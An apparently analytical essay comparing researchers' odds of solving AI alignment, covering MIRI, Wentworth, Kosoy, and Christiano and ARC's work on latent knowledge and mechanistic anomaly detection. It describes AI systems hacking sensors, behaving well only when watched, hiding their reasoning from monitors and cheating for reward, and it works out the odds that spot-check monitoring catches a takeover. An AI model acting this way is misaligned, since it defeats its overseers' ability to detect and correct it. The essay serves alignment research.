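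Omohundro answered that engineers could constrain a system's behaviour. To keep a robot butler at home, for example, they would formally describe its location and the edges of the property, then prove that it never crosses them. That seems workable for limited tasks, but it doesn't help much with a system that has to design something no human can check, which is the kind Yudkowsky thought necessary. Omohundro also expected the field to move away from large neural networks fairly quickly, and five years later it hasn't. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any theory of ideal agents that has no account of learned weights. One critic in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* wanted MIRI's core team to try aligning neural networks before dismissing everyone else's work.

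In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that doubling its chances would only take them from 0% to 0%. He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", and defined dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Going from 50% to 67% adds one unit, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.2%. This scale gives people a reason to keep working even when they expect to fail, because a tiny increase in probability can count as much as a large one.

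The zero was a figure of speech. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Soares's and Yudkowsky's approval, that the talk of a new "strategy" was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. MIRI's researchers were not all equally pessimistic. In a survey a year earlier, five of them estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended. They answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers may not represent the staff, but three of these researchers gave at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome.

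Yudkowsky also said he might give a plan a 50% chance in practice if it seemed certain to work on paper, even to him, but no chance if it seemed 40% likely to work on paper. By this rule, Dewey's 10% for mature HRAD would become roughly zero. Yudkowsky compared alignment to early rocketry, where an engineer's mistakes usually make the rocket explode sooner and almost never make it fly better.

He did not believe alignment was impossible in principle. He thought a textbook from the future might contain a simple solution that worked reliably. But simple ideas can take decades to find. Researchers took that long to replace the sigmoid, a basic formula inside neural networks, with an even simpler one that works better. He expected AGI to arrive before alignment researchers had found their simple solution.

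### MIRI turns to policy

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it now expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. It still supported agent foundations, though on a smaller scale, and its default expectation was human extinction. In a footnote, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. They preferred to make people smarter first and leave the problem to them.

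MIRI explained in its April newsletter that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. Its pessimism about alignment therefore applies to a world without such a halt. MIRI's strategy makes sense only if alignment is considerably more likely to succeed with decades more time, but it has not given a number for that probability.

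A commenter on the January update quoted another reason Soares had given earlier for losing hope, which was that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". Soares didn't think the problem was far beyond the sort that humanity has solved before. Having to master it before spending much time with real AGIs made it harder, but that alone didn't remove his hope. The commenter inferred that alignment breakthroughs might surprise Soares less than they would surprise Yudkowsky, and added that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares.

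By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was asking donors to judge the chance that a public campaign would slow AI down, and its odds of completing a theory had mostly stopped mattering to their decision. According to a reply in the comments (MIRI, 2025), MIRI's past was a poor guide because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. The best evidence the reply offered that MIRI could succeed at unfamiliar work was its recent book and the publicity around it.

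### Wentworth's better-than-even odds

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, agreed with MIRI that people were fundamentally confused about agency and that most alignment work was not addressing the confusion. In *The Plan*, published in late 2021 within weeks of Yudkowsky's discussion, he gave his own approach better than "a 50/50 chance of working in time". Its two main steps were to sort out the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them.

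His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, so he wasn't relying on it being distant. He expected the study of agency to become a mature field within about five years, with agreed questions and tools for answering them. If AGI came sooner, he would keep working on theory until 18 to 24 months were left, then build the best system he could from whatever he understood. Success could therefore include an incomplete theory, which makes the outcome he was estimating easier to reach than completing agent foundations.

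Wentworth answered the objection that MIRI had made slow progress over years of work by saying that it had been asking slightly wrong questions. MIRI wanted to know how to build an AGI with certain guarantees, whereas he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. For example, MIRI had modelled "tiling agents", which create copies of themselves, as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw an agent that copies itself as the starting point for a model of evolution. If researchers add small errors to the copies, they can compare the model with real organisms. He expected the general theory to be easier to find because there is so much data to check it against.

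Wentworth has returned to the plan every year since:

- **2022.** In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he reported that progress matched his own gut estimate of eight years, now down to seven, and might be slightly ahead of it. He had expected things to go worse than his gut predicted, so he became a little more optimistic. In January 2023 the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy (2023) was still advertising his better-than-even odds and the 10 to 15 years.
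- **2023.** In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he presented the plan as a "median happy trajectory", one of several ways things could go well. The second step had changed. Researchers would now look inside a trained AI for a concept that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI towards it.
- **2024.** In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) he wrote that a new idea, natural latents, had basically solved his biggest mathematical problem, which was that the theory couldn't cope with approximation. The next job was to make it work in practice, ultimately by building a product and getting feedback from users.
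- **2025.** In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he and his collaborators were looking for their next foothold and didn't yet know what it would look like. He gave no new odds.

Wentworth's timetable has slipped at least once. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but in 2024 he was still working on the gap between theory and practice. His forecast of a mature field within five years falls due around now. At the end of 2025 he could list the open problems in some detail, which is part of what he meant by maturity, but he didn't have the tools. Reading concepts out of any trained model was supposed to be one of the main ways the field would mature, yet he described the study of how networks represent the world as "wide open". This is a reason to lower his original odds, unless his deadline has also moved back,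 which recent AI progress makes hard to believe.

### What Wentworth thinks is left to do

Most of Wentworth's research is about abstraction, the question of why some ways of summarising the world work better than others. In a box of gas, for example, molecules collide so often that any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until almost nothing about individual molecules is predictable. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, even to a superintelligence. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. If many human concepts are natural abstractions, an AI should learn them too, and researchers should be able to find them inside it.

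A natural latent makes the idea precise. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and L a summary of them. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Redundancy.** Someone who sees only X₁, or only X₂, can work out L.
- **Mediation.** Once L is known, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).

For example, suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The coin's frequency of heads is a natural latent because either batch gives a good estimate of it, and anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the afternoon's flips from the morning's.

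Wentworth listed what was still missing at the end of 2025:

| Open problem | What researchers have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Conditions for which information matters at a distance | The natural format for that information |
| Laws | The variables that belong in a high-level law, such as a gas law | A general way to find the law that connects them |
| Filling in detail | A summary of the long-range information | A way to generate realistic low-level detail from it |
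| Learning | Some candidate mathematical tools | An account of how training stores the structure of the world in a network |

The first three problems concern the world and the last concerns minds. Wentworth expects progress on either side to make the other much easier.

Commenters questioned parts of this list. Wentworth asks why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by wires, and suspects the format reflects something general about high-level descriptions. One commenter thought it might only reflect the limits of human attention. Nobody diagrams why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If the commenter is right, diagrams show which parts of the world people can understand, and an AI with a larger working memory might divide the world up differently.

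Another commenter doubted singular learning theory, one of the tools for the learning problem, because it describes an idealised learner that compares every possible setting of a network's weights. Real training explores only nearby settings, so it can find a complicated solution only by building it up in useful pieces. The search time for a mechanism with 1,000 parts is exponential in 1,000 if the mechanism does nothing until every part is in place, but exponential in only 50 if it can be built from useful pieces of at most 50 parts each. A theory that ignores this difference could predict that networks learn things they never find in practice.

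### Pointing an AI at human values

Even with a complete theory of abstraction, researchers would still have to complete the last step, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This step assumes that an AI contains a good concept to aim at and planning machinery that someone can redirect towards it. Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* challenged both assumptions.

The energy of a gas is a natural concept because of physics, but love and humour may depend on having a human mind. An AI built differently might lack these concepts or have only rough versions of them. People also change their values as they learn and reflect, so capturing their present values might not be enough. The AI might instead need a concept like "what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer". This idea is not simple enough for a network to pick up by itself, and even if it did, nobody knows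 how to make it the AI's goal.

The second criticism was that a mind may not store its goal in any one place. One commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a brain surgeon with perfect tools could make a small edit that led this person to spend much of the time on one problem in number theory. Ten minutes of interest seems possible, but over decades the person would start to wonder why they were doing it. The surgeon can't remove that habit, because a mathematician needs the same open-ended questioning to make progress. Values seem to be spread through the whole mind, and replacing them might be as hard as building a new mind.

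Another participant replied that people redirect their own planning all the time. They can ask what they would do if they had completely different goals, and the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. They also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and applying the same general abilities to each arbitrary subgoal in turn. An edit might make use of the same mechanism. The critic accepted this for short periods and, after a few hours' thought, became somewhat more optimistic about longer ones, at least for well-defined research problems, though human values still looked much harder.

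Wentworth partly answers this in his writing. In *The Plan*, he hopes that once the tools exist, measurement will settle questions such as whether "human" is a natural abstraction. He also regards retargeting as only one way the plan could end, and he concentrates on natural abstraction because he thinks most other plans with any hope get stuck on it too. That is a decent reason to do the research even if retargeting fails, but a weaker defence of better-than-even odds, which require one of those endings to work.

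Wentworth's odds depend on having several ways to use the theory that don't share a weakness, and the first criticism is that they may all share one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers complete the theory in time, and three ways to use it, each with a 50% chance of working. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.875, or 52.5%. If all three need human values to be a natural abstraction, and nothing else can go wrong, they succeed or fail together, and the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

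### Other agendas without odds

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from formal guarantees. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* divides the agenda into three tasks. The first is to prove that an algorithm meets some precisely defined requirements. These proofs often establish a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the algorithm does than the best available strategy. They must account for irreversible mistakes and for environments that the algorithm never considered possible, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to address the latter. The second task is to choose requirements that would actually ensure safety. The third is to deal with "non-Cartesian daemons", which threaten the system by routes outside its official inputs and outputs.

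In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy reviewed the problems, the insights so far and the directions left to explore. One result was Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed alignment method that Kosoy describes as hypothesised and that is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. For the agenda to protect anyone, its requirements must be right, its assumptions must cover the real danger and its theorems must be proved. It therefore depends more on every part succeeding than Wentworth's approach, which has several possible endings. Its advantage is clarity, since mathematicians can tell whether they have proved a theorem. Petillo makes a similar case for precision in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, arguing that questions about what it means for a machine to have goals become intractable when the terms are vague.

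In a recent online discussion, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations is like mathematicians following their curiosity, which is healthy and would eventually lead to calculus, but takes a very long time. He thought there might be a better approach that could solve alignment within 50 years, but as far as he knew nobody had found it. This isn't a probability, but 50 years is much longer than the eight Wentworth had in mind in 2021.

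### How similar views produce such different odds

Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth all think that alignment needs new basic understanding, that most researchers are working on the wrong things and that AGI could come within a couple of decades. Yet one is almost certain of failure, while another gave himself better than even odds of success.

Part of the gap comes from how each explains MIRI's slow progress. Imagine two researchers who both start with a 50% belief that a useful theory of agency is within reach. The first thinks a capable team would probably have shown clear progress by 2020 if it were. The second thinks MIRI asked the wrong questions and would have struggled either way. With invented numbers, the same disappointing decade affects them very differently:

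| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress if a theory is within reach | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of slow progress if it isn't | 95% | 95% |
| Belief that a theory is within reach, after seeing slow progress | 17% | 49% |

Wentworth reasons like the second researcher. The weakness of his position is that MIRI's mistakes can explain only MIRI's slow progress. He designed his own agenda to avoid those mistakes, so if it also moves slowly, the most likely explanation is that the subject is hard.

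They also differ in how they add up unlikely possibilities. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), several researchers discussed Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning from a "mainline", a single detailed picture of how the future will probably go. Shah and Christiano said they thought in terms of a broad spread of futures instead. Shah stressed that nothing in his method reduces a 5% probability to zero. Suppose alignment could succeed in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 3% chance. Adding these chances gives 30%, but someone who dismisses each one as unlikely ends up with a total near zero.

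One participant defended the demand for detail. He argued that people who describe the future one feature at a time can combine features that are incompatible, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. Showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that one number can be both. He proposed describing at least one hopeful future in full and checking that it makes sense, which he thought optimists about AGI almost never did. If some of the ten routes to success are impossible in this way, the true total probability is below 30%. But the check rules out only the routes that fail it, and gives no reason to treat the others as having no chance.

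Wentworth defended the same technique in that discussion, so a preference for concrete scenarios can't by itself explain the pessimism. The two differ more in what they expect when a plan meets an unforeseen problem. Yudkowsky expects surprises to make things worse, so he gives no credit to a plan that looks only fairly promising. Wentworth expects the first few practical applications of a theory to be hard and later ones to be much easier, as happened with electronics after the first working field-effect transistor. He therefore thinks an early success would raise the odds of everything that follows. Yudkowsky worries that success with weak systems may not carry over to the first one powerful enough to kill people, so no earlier result could fully reassure him.

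## Christiano's 25–50 per cent estimate and ARC's first years

In 2021 Christiano was closer to Wentworth's optimism than to Yudkowsky's despair, though he wasn't looking for a theory of agency. He had just left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team, largely to return to theory, and he was setting up ARC. In an essay on his research method, he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks like it works. He meant a way of training AI for which researchers can't think of a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The training method also had to be competitive enough that developers who used it wouldn't fall behind those who didn't.

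In *AMA*, an online question session held that spring, Christiano gave "like 50-50" odds of developing an algorithm that really looks on paper like it should work. He called this perhaps his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He said they doubted it would happen but were still excited for him to try.

The two figures measure slightly different things. In the essay, Christiano defended 50% as the probability that the task is possible at all, but researchers can fail to find an algorithm that exists. If there is a 50% chance that one exists, a 25% chance of finding it means that researchers succeed in half the cases where they could, and a 50% chance means that they succeed in all of them. The lower part of his range therefore fits better with a 50% chance that a solution exists, though he offered all these numbers as rough guesses and said it would be crazy to be confident on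 the basis of his intuitions.

### What the estimate leaves out

Christiano's estimate had no deadline. In the question session he gave 2065 as his median date for transformative AI, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040, and warned readers not to hold him to it, so he could have had decades of research in mind. He didn't give an estimate for the next five years, which would presumably have been lower.

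He also left out whether companies would use the result. Requiring the method to be competitive removes one obstacle, because nobody would have to accept a much worse product. Christiano was "reasonably optimistic" about getting good ideas adopted, though he gave no probability for it. ARC could publish the ideas, talk to AI companies, help the companies implement them, and advise people pressing the companies to take alignment seriously.

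The largest omission is whether a strategy that seems to work actually does. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety. At best he hoped for convincing arguments, followed by some years in which people tried to think of a way the strategy could fail and couldn't. Experiments might still turn up a failure nobody had imagined. Experiments would also be needed to settle practical questions, such as whether the safe method costs 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times as much. He expected the practical work to end up far larger than the theoretical work, even if the theory produced a very good algorithm. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted both kinds of work to go on at once.

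One commenter asked why the history of cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, since attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano's impression was that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance, but the people who build systems don't care enough to deal with them. He added that he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him real cases where the analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. If careful analysts usually foresee the attacks, surviving years of criticism is good evidence that an alignment method works.

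### Proposals and failure stories

Christiano alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails. If he finds such a story, he repairs or replaces the algorithm. The story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely. He hoped this would be faster than working out how AI systems behave in practice, because one story is enough to reject an idea. The resulting algorithm also wouldn't depend on correct predictions about future AI.

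He illustrated the process with three proposals, each meant to repair the one before.

In the human feedback approach, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show if it takes a given action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and hacks the cameras. The search prefers this plan because the faked footage can look better than any real future. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain.

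In **iterated amplification**, developers train AI assistants to help the raters, for example by pointing out consequences of a plan that people would miss. The assistants handle a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones. But if the main AI learned its picture of the world by searching through an enormous number of possible physical models, the assistants can't repeat that search in small pieces. Nobody can then check what the AI has worked out about events that the cameras don't show, such as what code is running on a distant computer. Developers need this knowledge to keep up with their competitors, but using it brings back the problem of hacked cameras.

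In **imitative generalisation**, developers search for a model that a person can understand, with help from assistants, and use to predict the video, rather than letting training choose any model that predicts it. Christiano then imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom and has a shortcut for reading the video directly from the atoms. The person's version needs all the atomic facts to make the predictions. Adding that a certain cluster of atoms is a burglar makes the description more complicated, and so less probable to begin with, without improving any prediction. The search therefore leaves such facts out, and the person can predict every frame without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

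The last story turned out to contain a mistake, because an AI can't simulate the world in atomic detail if the world includes the computer running the simulation. This saved the proposal only briefly, since the same problem arises whenever the AI thinks in concepts simpler than atoms but still foreign to people. Christiano decided the story could probably happen and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

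Another researcher doubted that the method was as quick as it sounded, because one story is enough to reject an algorithm, but accepting an algorithm requires an answer to every plausible story. The researcher added that a solution that works in toy cases may fail in practice. Christiano replied that every known algorithm still failed in the toy cases, so there would be plenty of fast progress to make first. He suspected that an algorithm that worked in all of them would have the right basic shape.

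### Whether a failure story is always available

Rohin Shah's objection concerns what the 25–50% means. Shah sees one underlying reason to worry about AI, which is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a system learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. He thought he could raise this worry against any algorithm. If it counts as a plausible failure story, no algorithm will ever pass, and the probability of success is close to zero.

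Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that it is plausible only if someone could fill in the details. He would first ask what the system had learned that made it behave well in training and kill people later. Then he would try to refute the story, perhaps by showing that training would have favoured some other system that performed better. Sometimes the added details contradict each other and the story fails.

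Shah tried to supply the details in general form. A system learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation the developers considered, then meets one they didn't, where the rule leads it to do something unsafe. Christiano said he would start roughly there, but would still want to know what the rule was and why it led the system to kill anyone. He accepted that nobody can specify every detail of a network with billions of parameters, so at some point he has to stop and judge whether the story is plausible enough. Shah concluded that they didn't really disagree, but that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop.

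This makes the estimate hard to check. Two researchers could examine the same algorithm in 2030, and one could declare success while the other still found Shah's story plausible. Christiano's 25–50% is best read as the chance of satisfying Christiano, or people who share his sense of what is plausible.

### Why he thought it was possible

Part of his confidence came from his own progress. Ten years earlier the project had seemed much harder to him, and he felt he had since replaced vague hopes with ideas that suited existing machine learning. His record is also a reason for caution. In the comments he said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, but by 2021 he was using it as an example of an algorithm that fails.

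He also thought that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable or provably impossible, and he expected worst-case alignment to be similar. He thought it would be worth working on even if it proved as hard as P versus NP. The research could also succeed by giving a good explanation of why alignment is impossible in some simple case, although the 25–50% doesn't count that outcome. He acknowledged that alignment is much less precisely stated than most theoretical problems, which weakens the comparison with algorithmic problems.

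Finally, Christiano felt that egregious misalignment was an extreme and somewhat strange failure, which people who knew what they were doing should be able to avoid. One critic found this bizarre, since both of them expected such misalignment from almost any simple training scheme anyone could write down. Another commenter answered that most possible bridge designs would also collapse at once, yet real bridges rarely do. The critic replied that somebody must first be able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and nobody could do that for AI. Christiano compared the problem to insecure software, which programmers also produce by default and which also comes from avoidable mistakes.

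Later experience supports the critic's view that the failure arises easily. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that training environments like those used for real products have produced egregious misalignment when models found ways to cheat for reward. This is consistent with Christiano's claim, which was only that the failure is avoidable.

Someone asked Christiano how many more ideas, each about as big as learning human values by observing behaviour, the field needed before it would know how to build human-level AI safely. His median was somewhere between 10 and 20, but he gave significant probability to zero and to very high numbers. So he was very uncertain about how much work was left, even though he gave near-even odds on an algorithm.

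### Eliciting latent knowledge

The stories against amplification and imitative generalisation both end with an AI that has information people can't access. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), made this its central problem and asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events off camera.

Their main example, quoted in *Core assumptions of ELK*, is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI's plans are too complicated for people to follow. After one of them, the camera shows the diamond in place, but the plan may have swapped it for a fake or interfered with the camera. The AI's predictions depend on what happened, so the information is somewhere in the network.

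The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions, using cases where people already know the answers. Two very different habits would earn full marks:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Answer from a system that reports what it knows | Answer from a system that predicts what people will believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
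| Thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

Only the last case separates the habits, and people can't use it in training because they would mark the wrong answer as correct. More examples of the other cases don't help. Developers need some reason to expect training to produce the honest habit.

ARC described the core difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. It recommended the report as the clearest way to understand its plan for solving alignment in the worst case. The report mainly contributed many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. That is progress by the standards of Christiano's method, but the report didn't offer an algorithm that works in every imagined scenario.

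### The presumption of independence

If two systems give the same answers in every case that people can check, the difference between them lies in how they reach those answers. ARC then looked for a way to explain a network's behaviour, and in particular for a definition of a good explanation. Its 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, set out part of the problem. Christiano described the programme to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

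Christiano thought that proofs about interesting properties of large networks were almost certainly out of reach, which is why ARC turned to heuristic arguments. Their starting point is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), unless there is a known reason to think otherwise

Mathematicians already reason about prime numbers in this way. One example is estimating how often a number near one million and the number two above it are both prime. About 7.2% of numbers that size are prime, so the first estimate is 0.072 × 0.072, or 0.52%. But all these primes are odd, and if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, which doubles the estimate to about 1.05%. Among any three consecutive odd numbers, one is divisible by 3, which makes it less likely that both members of a pair are prime, and the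 estimate falls to 0.79%. Further corrections bring it to about 0.69%. None of these estimates is proved, but each is a reasonable best guess given the structure that people have noticed so far.

ARC hoped to do the same with the weights of a network. For instance, if two sets of weights are similar, one might argue that the quantities they compute will tend to rise and fall together. ARC lacked a heuristic estimator, a general rule that combines several such arguments into one estimate. The hard cases are those where two sensible arguments lead to different numbers. Christiano told Patel that much of ARC's daily work was finding principles that each seemed reasonable and then trying to reconcile them.

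People would not be able to read these explanations. Christiano expected one to be about as large as the network it explained, perhaps a trillion numbers, with a computer finding it during training. He thought explaining why a network works seems to many people far harder than training it partly because developers use enormous computing power to find the network and almost none to find the explanation. ARC's Matching Sampling Principle, the ambition to match or beat sampling for every architecture, came later.

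### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's main use for such explanations was mechanistic anomaly detection, or raising an alarm when a system behaves well for a different reason than it did in training. Patel asked about an AI that is already deceptive in training and waits until it can get away with misbehaving. Christiano called this the typical case he would like to catch.

Suppose an AI never stabs anyone in training, but only because it always concludes that someone is watching. More tests wouldn't reveal this, but any correct explanation of its restraint has to include that conclusion. Some quantity among the AI's internal numbers stands for "someone is watching", and the explanation holds only while that quantity is switched on. If it switches off in a new situation, a monitor can detect that the explanation no longer applies and stop the AI before it acts, even if nobody knows what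 the quantity means.

Every new situation differs from training in some way, so a monitor that reacted to all differences would raise an alarm in every one. The explanation is supposed to show which differences matter. If good behaviour depends on one quantity, the monitor can ignore changes in other quantities.

Patel then asked whether a clever AI could disguise its thoughts. Christiano thought this would be hard, because an AI that behaves differently in training and in the real world has to check somewhere which one it is in. That check is part of the explanation of its behavior, so the monitor can detect when the result changes. This argument is strong if ARC can find explanations that leave out nothing important, but if an explanation omits the check, the monitor won't detect the rebellion.

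Running the monitor all the time might take a lot of compute. Christiano suggested that checking one decision in a thousand could be enough if a takeover needed many AI systems to cooperate. With random checks, a conspiracy that took 10,000 suspicious decisions would go undetected with a probability of 0.999^10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000, but a disaster that took a single decision would go undetected 99.9% of the time.

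### Alfour's objection

In December 2022 Christiano discussed alignment with Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture, who was pessimistic because he thought the problem was hard, developers were racing, and little time was left. Neither estimated the chance that ARC's theory would succeed, but both estimated the share of total investment that companies would put into alignment. Christiano expected 5–50%, depending on how serious the risk looked, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano also thought that concern about safety might delay AI by three to six months if the warning signs were subtle, and by one to two years in his median scenario for a bad outcome, though delays of that length wouldn't help much if the theory needed decades.

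Alfour worried mainly about systems larger than one network. An AI that keeps notes on the internet, uses other programs and discovers new techniques may become part of a bigger process whose aims no single network represents. Christiano agreed that such a process could in principle disempower humanity without anything inside the network representing that fact, and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, wouldn't help much. He compared the problem to the way writing changed human culture, and expected aligned AI systems to be better placed than people to deal with it. He expected AI to speed up the work on keeping the change safe as well as the change itself.

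The objection also applies to mechanistic anomaly detection. An explanation derived from a network's weights could be perfectly accurate and still leave out a plan that exists only in the combination of the network, its notes and its tools. Neither Christiano nor Alfour was sure how similar Alfour's worry was to the "sharp left turn", Soares and Yudkowsky's name for a jump in capabilities that would make existing alignment methods fail.

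### The odds in October 2023

Patel asked Christiano how likely ARC's research was to succeed. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of the best case, where explanations accurately reflect reality and work for every application ARC had in mind (the automatic transcript prints "1020 percent"). He again set no deadline. He thought partial results were more likely but gave no figure. If the project failed, he thought the most likely reason would be that the properties ARC wanted from an explanation were incoherent or impossibly hard to achieve.

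Christiano's 2021 and 2023 estimates are for different events, so they can't be compared directly, although the second is about half the first. The 2021 guess covers any alignment algorithm that survives the search for failure stories, while the 2023 estimate covers a single research programme and requires its explanations to be right, not merely convincing on paper. Someone could give the explanations a 15% chance and allow another 15% for a worst-case solution of some other kind, for a total of 30%, which is inside the 2021 range. Christiano may well have become more pessimistic, but these two figures don't show it. The roughly 10% that he gave ARC's most ambitious goals in 2026 is better compared with the 2023 estimate than with the 2021 one.

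Four people were then working on ARC's project full time, and Christiano put the total effort so far at about three years of one person's work. He said they had no beautiful results yet, and nobody had solved an open problem for which ARC had offered a prize. A doctoral student who proposed the topic would have to tell a supervisor that there was a good chance of proving nothing in two years. But the lack of results was only weak evidence against the programme, because three person-years is very little for a hard theoretical problem and Christiano thought someone with a new angle might still find a solution within three to six months.

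He considered ARC's work "quite a good bet overall" but didn't want most of the field to join it. He thought more people should work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, than on ARC's kind of theory. He expected ordinary interpretability to be useful in the typical case even without a formal definition of a good explanation. ARC's contribution would matter most if large networks turned out not to break down into pieces a person can understand.

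## ARC's 10 per cent estimate of 2026 and its critics

Christiano put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at 10–20% in 2023 and about 10% in 2026. His estimate changed little even though ARC's research programme changed a great deal. ARC had been looking for one general rule that could combine any set of heuristic arguments. It now builds estimators for one type of network at a time and compares each with sampling, so outsiders can see whether an estimator works.

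### From explanations to estimates

Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, published an overview of the older plan in October 2024. A computer would build an explanation of a network while the network trained, and ARC would use the explanation for two things. One was low probability estimation, which means working out how often a model would do something too rare to turn up in tests. The other was mechanistic anomaly detection, the alarm for good behaviour that has an unfamiliar cause. ARC's first experimental paper, announced on its blog, tried a small version of low probability estimation by estimating how often a language model would produce a particular rare word or part of a word.

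The plan relied on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation does something a sensible heuristic argument would rule out, there must be a structural reason. For example, a circuit that handles three bits and never loses information shuffles the eight possible inputs in one of 40,320 ways. If someone wires many components together at random and the circuit returns every input unchanged, luck is a poor explanation. The reason might be that the second half of the circuit undoes the first. ARC claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better argument can explain the failure.

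This is hard to test for mathematics in general, let alone for a large network. Around the middle of 2025, ARC arrived at the Matching Sampling Principle, which gave its researchers a more definite problem to work on. An estimator only has to match sampling on average over random networks of one kind, so it can fail badly on a few of them and still pass. ARC can also divide the work, for example by asking one academic to study transformers (the architecture behind language models) and another to study a system from physics.

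In the prime factor example from his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer assumes that numbers with an even count of prime factors are about as common as those with an odd count, and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption. Winer noted that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. The hypothesis actually implies only that the scores cancel out about as well as coin flips would, but that is enough for the estimator here.

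The argument is far more accurate than sampling in this case. If the scores behave like coin flips, their total over 2^30 numbers will be around 2^15, or 33,000, above or below zero, which makes the true average about 0.00003 above or below zero. Answering "zero" without checking any numbers is therefore wrong by about 0.00003, while reporting the average score of 1,000 random numbers is typically wrong by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Sampling would need about a billion checks to match the argument, and there are only about a billion numbers in the range.

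An estimator like this can also be badly wrong. If the list contained only perfect squares, every score would be +1, because each prime factor of a square appears an even number of times. The estimator would still start at zero and move to 1 only after someone pointed out the pattern. ARC calls this kind of information "advice".

For neural networks, ARC applies the same idea one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4. It computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. A textbook formula then gives the neuron's average output:

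5 / √(2π) = 1.99

Running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.3. The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves or vary independently. ARC deals with this by carrying a set of statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, and the later ones describe the shape of the distribution in more detail. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer.

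### How far ARC has got

Winer lists five ingredients that the full plan needs, the last of them optional. They were at very different stages in mid-2026:

| Ingredient | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Beat sampling for wide, simple networks with random weights |
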